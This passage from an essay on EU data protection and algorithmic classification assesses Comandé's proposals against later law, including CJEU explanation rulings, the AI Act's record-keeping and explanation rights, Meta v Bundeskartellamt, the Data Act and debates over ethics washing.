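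The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access if it would reveal a business secret. A company that wants to withhold information must now give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Comandé had treated secrecy as an obstacle that users might have to work around together. After this judgment, the authority or court can at least examine the information, even if the customer sees only part of it.

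The judgment thus meets Comandé's demand for readable results and goes further by requiring reasons. It only implicitly meets his demand to establish which model a company used. Dun & Bradstreet cannot explain the procedure it "actually applied" to CK unless it knows which one that was, but the Court did not order companies to keep dated copies of their models. It also did not require them to disclose error rates, so a customer could receive a clear and honest explanation from a company whose model is usually wrong.

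The right also applies only to personal data and to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Court did not have to decide whether a higher price or an embarrassing advertisement could qualify, so the judgment does not test the broad reading that Malgieri and Comandé proposed. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, still calls explainability a "fundamental – yet controversial" requirement of EU data protection law.

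### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to meeting Comandé's demand for records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants among the high-risk uses. Such logs could help an investigator reconstruct a decision, but Article 12 does not expressly require them to show which version of a model produced each output. The Act also partly meets his demand on errors. Article 15 requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use, which inform the company using the system, not the people it classifies.

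Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right covers decisions in which a human plays a real part. It also applies whether or not the data were personal, so it could in principle protect someone a company had classified anonymously. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

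The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is separate from the proposal to redefine personal data, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Articles 12 and 15 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. In *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing on the timetable, Tristan Marcelin attributes the delay partly to late technical standards.

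Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, as it was not postponed. But it protects people only against decisions involving high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before then.

Older systems may stay outside the Act for longer. Under the 2026 regulation, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if the systems' designs change significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A lender whose model adjusts its weights every night could argue that the model's design has stayed the same. If that argument succeeded, the Act would not require the lender to keep records, even though Comandé asked for records because such models constantly change.

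## The four layers of regulation Comandé proposed

An explanation helps people only after a company has classified them. Comandé also wants to change what happens earlier, when the company writes its terms, collects data and designs its software. He proposes four layers of measures. Courts and regulators would reinterpret existing law, individuals would get technology to control their data, legislators would create property-like rights in data, and developers would build ethics into algorithms.

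Comandé's plan is less orderly than a list of four layers suggests. He covers them in three subsections, discussing property together with technology, and says that no layer has a leading role so far. He suggests that technology for a market in personal data, led by the people the data concern, might start wider change, but adds that the first step is to put privacy at the centre of the law. Reinterpretation therefore seems to come first, though he does not say how much of it must succeed before the other layers can work.

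The chapter's full title promises "first ethico-legal principles", and Comandé's text supports six:

1. The power to classify people brings duties as well as rights.
2. Protection should not depend on whether the company knows who someone is.
3. Companies should collect and use only the data they need for a stated purpose (the *necessity principle*), and should design their products and contracts around that limit.
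4. A company must be able to establish which model it used, and people must be able to read at least the results.
5. Courts and regulators should read the branches of law together.
6. People should have protection for the data they generate comparable to what companies have for their models.

The GDPR already contained the principles of necessity and accountability.

### Reading existing laws together

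Comandé proposes that judges and regulators interpret existing consumer, competition, contract and liability law in light of privacy, an approach he calls "privacy as a framework" that needs no new statute. He thinks companies benefit from keeping these fields separate because they can describe themselves differently in each. Search engines, for example, present themselves as neutral collectors of users' preferences, but claim free-speech rights when somebody challenges how they select results. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal court in New York accepted the free-speech argument.

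His best example is an app that will not work unless it gets all the personal data on a phone. If data protection rules do not stop this, Comandé suggests, the terms demanding the data might still count as unfair contract terms, an unfair commercial practice or anticompetitive conduct. Under EU law an unfair term does not bind the consumer, so the company could not rely on it to take the data. A consumer authority can act against an unfair practice without waiting for anyone to sue. Competition law is harder to use, because the authority must normally show that the company dominates a market or has colluded with others.

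Italy's competition authority also enforces consumer law. In May 2017, the month the book appeared, it used that law to fine WhatsApp €3 million for leading users to believe they had to share their data with Facebook to keep using the app. That case involved personal data, but consumer law can also apply without it. A travel website that misleads visitors about why they see expensive hotels first could break the law without knowing who they are.

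The best-known test came in competition law. Facebook's terms allowed it to collect data on its users from other services and link the data to their accounts. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered it to stop collecting data without consent (Euronews, 2023). The authority reasoned that the terms broke the GDPR and that this breach was an abuse of Facebook's dominant position. Facebook's parent company, Meta, argued that the authority had exceeded its powers.

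In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023), the Court of Justice mostly sided with the authority. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reproduces the ruling in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023). A competition authority may find that a company's terms breach the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance. It cannot depart from a decision the responsible data protection authority already made on the same or similar terms. If no such decision exists, it must consult the data protection authorities, and may proceed if they raise no objection or do not reply within a reasonable time.

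The law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *ECJ decision in the Facebook case* (2023), reports that some commentators had objected that competition law is not a general instrument for solving data protection problems. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Getting Clued into the Interplay between Data Protection Regulation and Competition Law* (2023), the court implicitly reprimanded the Bundeskartellamt for overstretching its powers. "Reprimand" seems too strong for a ruling that let the authority rely on the GDPR, although the duty to consult limits what it can do alone. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt: Something Old, Something New*, in the journal *European Papers*, suggests that the court's reasoning could also apply to the European Commission.

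The ruling supports Comandé's method but does little for anonymities. The Bundeskartellamt used competition law to act on a breach of the GDPR, and without personal data there would have been no breach. The online bookshop that sorts visitors by three characteristics is also unlikely to dominate its market. Consumer law is more promising against such a company.

A harder problem for "privacy as a framework" is that the branches of law can conflict. Since 2021 Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before they track people across other companies' apps and websites, which is roughly the kind of limit Comandé wanted. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million for how it had done this. The authority found the method disproportionate and harmful to smaller publishers, though it did not object to the aim of protecting privacy. Comandé puts privacy at the centre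 of the law but does not say when other legal aims should take priority over it.

### Tools for people who do not read notices

Consumer law and data protection law both try to help the weaker party by requiring companies to provide information. The Court of Justice assumes a consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. In a 1995 case about sauces, it held that shoppers who care about the ingredients read the label. Comandé contrasts this assumption with an estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that a typical person would need 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, to read every privacy policy they encounter, not including the contracts.

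The clauses are hard to understand even for people who find the time to read them, because they are long and vague and use concepts that most readers do not know. Their layout also encourages people to treat them as a formality. Yet the law treats anyone who clicks "accept" as having made a free and rational choice. Comandé argues that companies cannot lawfully cut down the information they must provide, so users need software that selects what matters to them and compares offers. In a more ambitious version, users would control their own data and license access to companies.

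A language model can now summarise a privacy policy in seconds, so the software for reading notices is no longer the hard part. But a user who learns that an app will copy their contacts still has to accept this or do without the app, and comparing offers helps little if every offer contains the same demand. Comandé mentions the lack of alternatives several times, but says in a footnote to this proposal that he will not address it.

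His partial answer is strict enforcement of the necessity principle. Suppose a torch app requires access to a phone's contacts, and the user's software blocks it. The user gains nothing if the app is then allowed to shut itself down. But if the law forbids the app from requiring data that a torch does not need, the app has to work without the contacts, and a company that still wants them must offer something in return. Comandé therefore thinks that technology without enforcement will never produce a different market for data.

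The history of browser signals suggests that Comandé is right. He notes that Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track users, had little success. Websites could ignore it. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, is technically similar, but California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat it as a valid request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state, including that it had ignored the signal.

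*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* also made the necessity principle stricter. According to FRA's record of the ruling, a social network can justify combining data from many sources as necessary for its contract with users only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to the contract's main subject matter. A torch app would easily fail this test. The social network could still ask for consent, and the Court held that even a dominant company can obtain valid consent. But dominance is an important factor in judging whether users consented freely, and the company must prove that they did.

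Personal data stores have not become a normal way of dealing with websites. The best known is Solid, a project led by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. People keep their data in "pods" and decide which apps may read them. The EU tried to encourage data intermediaries through its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. Intermediaries must notify a public authority and may not use the data they handle for their own purposes. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making this regime voluntary, as part of the Digital Omnibus.

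These rules may lead people to trust an intermediary, but they give companies no reason to deal with one when they can get the data directly. Comandé acknowledged that businesses would have to agree to join a system in which people can withhold unnecessary data. He also admitted that people would struggle to regain control over much of the data algorithms use, including data from loyalty cards and motorway tolls. A data store would not help against the bookshop, because the shop gets the hour, the device and the page from the visit itself.

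### Property in data

A company that gathers data as an economic activity can protect the results as trade secrets. The people who generate the data are not in a comparable position, and Comandé would give them "some form of property protection" to reduce this imbalance. He is tentative about the form. He considers treating personal data as at least partly the property of the person they concern, and elsewhere suggests that people might protect their anonymities as their own trade secrets.

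The trade-secret idea is ingenious but would achieve little under the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets. The directive protects information only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The movements of the driver's phone would probably not qualify, since the network operator and several apps may already have this data. The directive also allows independent discovery, so a company that worked out the driver's supposed habits from its own observations would not violate it.

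Ordinary property raises a different difficulty because owners can sell it. Apps that now require access to a phone's data would require ownership of the data instead, in terms that users would still not read. Julie Cohen made this kind of objection in *Examined Lives* (2000), warning that property rights could produce more trade in personal information and less privacy. Comandé cites her in a footnote, along with Eli Noam and Vera Bergelson, for "concerns over propertization", but does not answer her. The citations of Noam and Bergelson are odd, because in the next sentence he cites the same paper by Noam as a theory of how a market in personal data could work, and Bergelson's article, whose subtitle begins "Toward Property Rights", argues in favour of such rights.

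Owning their data would also give individuals very little bargaining power. If one of the 240 buyers in the bookshop's data owned the record of their visit and withdrew it, the shop would have 239 sales from 1,999 visits, and the purchase rate in its model would fall from 12% to 11.96%. The model would work as before, including on the buyer who had withdrawn. The shop therefore has no reason to pay more than a very small amount for any single record, and people would have to bargain together to get a better price.

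Pałka (2023), in *Harmed While Anonymous*, distinguishes two kinds of harm, which helps explain why ownership does not address the main problem. *Unwanted disclosure* happens when others learn something about a person against that person's will. *Detrimental use* happens when a company uses data it already has to manipulate people, discriminate against them or charge them more. Pałka argues that the legal line between personal and non-personal data works for disclosure but fails for detrimental use, which does not require knowing who anyone is. Comandé starts from a very similar premise. Pałka proposes a more modest remedy than Comandé, a category of "data about humans" that would guide future policy without changing the GDPR. Property rights mainly help people decide who gets their data, so they are better suited to preventing disclosure than to preventing the use of a model built from other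 people's records.

The EU has given users a right to access data instead of ownership of it. Under its Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, people who own or rent a connected product, such as a car, can obtain the data it generates and have it passed to another company. The right also covers non-personal data, so the data need not identify anyone. The manufacturer may use the non-personal data only under a contract with the user. This is the closest EU law comes to what Comandé wanted, although users may not read the contract.

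The driver in his example could use the Act to obtain the car's record of stopping and starting. But the Act does not cover information that a company has inferred from the data through further investment, so the company would not have to share the label "sex addict". In exceptional cases, a manufacturer can also refuse to hand over trade secrets if it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely. Because drivers get the raw data but not the company's model, the Act may help one who wants an independent garage to repair the car, but not one who wants to know why certain advertisements keep appearing.

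### Ethics as a rule of the profession

Comandé gives several reasons for building ethics into the design of algorithms. Legal and technical attempts to correct the imbalance between companies and users had so far failed, and reinterpreting the law would take courts, scholars and authorities a long time. Ethics was already influencing business decisions. Developers could use the technology behind an algorithm to monitor how it behaves in practice. They could also adopt ethical principles as rules of their profession, in theory without their employers' approval.

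The comparison with a profession is weak. A doctor who breaks the rules of medicine can lose their licence to practise, but most software developers don't need a licence, and no professional body can stop them from working. A developer who refuses to build the model that targets the driver may lose the job to someone who will. Comandé does not say who would write the rules or what would happen to those who broke them.

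Comandé was right that ethics could move faster than law. The European Commission presented its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, five years before the EU adopted the AI Act. But the guidelines also showed the danger of relying on ethics. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the 52-member expert group that wrote them, called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud", though still the best text of its kind in the world. His article, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, has "ethics washing" in its title, a term for advertising ethical principles to look responsible or delay regulation without changing what an organisation does.

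Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, explains why ethics by design cannot protect rights on its own. Ethical values do not always correspond to fundamental rights, and ethical theories conflict. Nobody can enforce ethical norms the way a court enforces law. Ethics also has no procedure for weighing values against each other and no authority to end a dispute. Two conscientious developers at the bookshop could disagree indefinitely about whether to log every decision or keep no records, but a court or regulator can settle the matter.

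Moraes prefers *legal protection by design*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's idea that developers should build legally binding safeguards into a system while people can still contest in court what it does. His example is the cookie banner, which is supposed to put the GDPR's rules on consent into a website's design. The example is discouraging, as Moraes recognises, because many banners trick people into accepting more cookies than they need, and someone still has to check that the design meets the legal requirement.

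This objection counts against Comandé's hope that developers could act without waiting for the law. It does not defeat his proposal, because he meant ethics to complete the other three layers, not replace them. In *Ethics Lost in Translation*, Carnat (2023) argues that accountability can bridge the gap between ethical guidelines and enforceable regulation. This fits the 2017 chapter's definition of accountability, which covers both.

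Comandé's later work puts more weight on the law. His curriculum vitae lists a 2020 article called "Unfolding the Legal Component of Trustworthy AI: A must to avoid Ethics Washing", whose title presents law as necessary for credible ethics. Similarly, a 2021 submission on the proposed AI Act, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and the Council* (Amram, 2021), offers practical tools for linking ethics with law to avoid ethics washing. The 2020 article is better evidence of Comandé's own view, because the catalogue of SoBigData, a European research infrastructure, names Denise Amram of Sant'Anna as the submission's creator and Comandé only as the maintainer of the entry.
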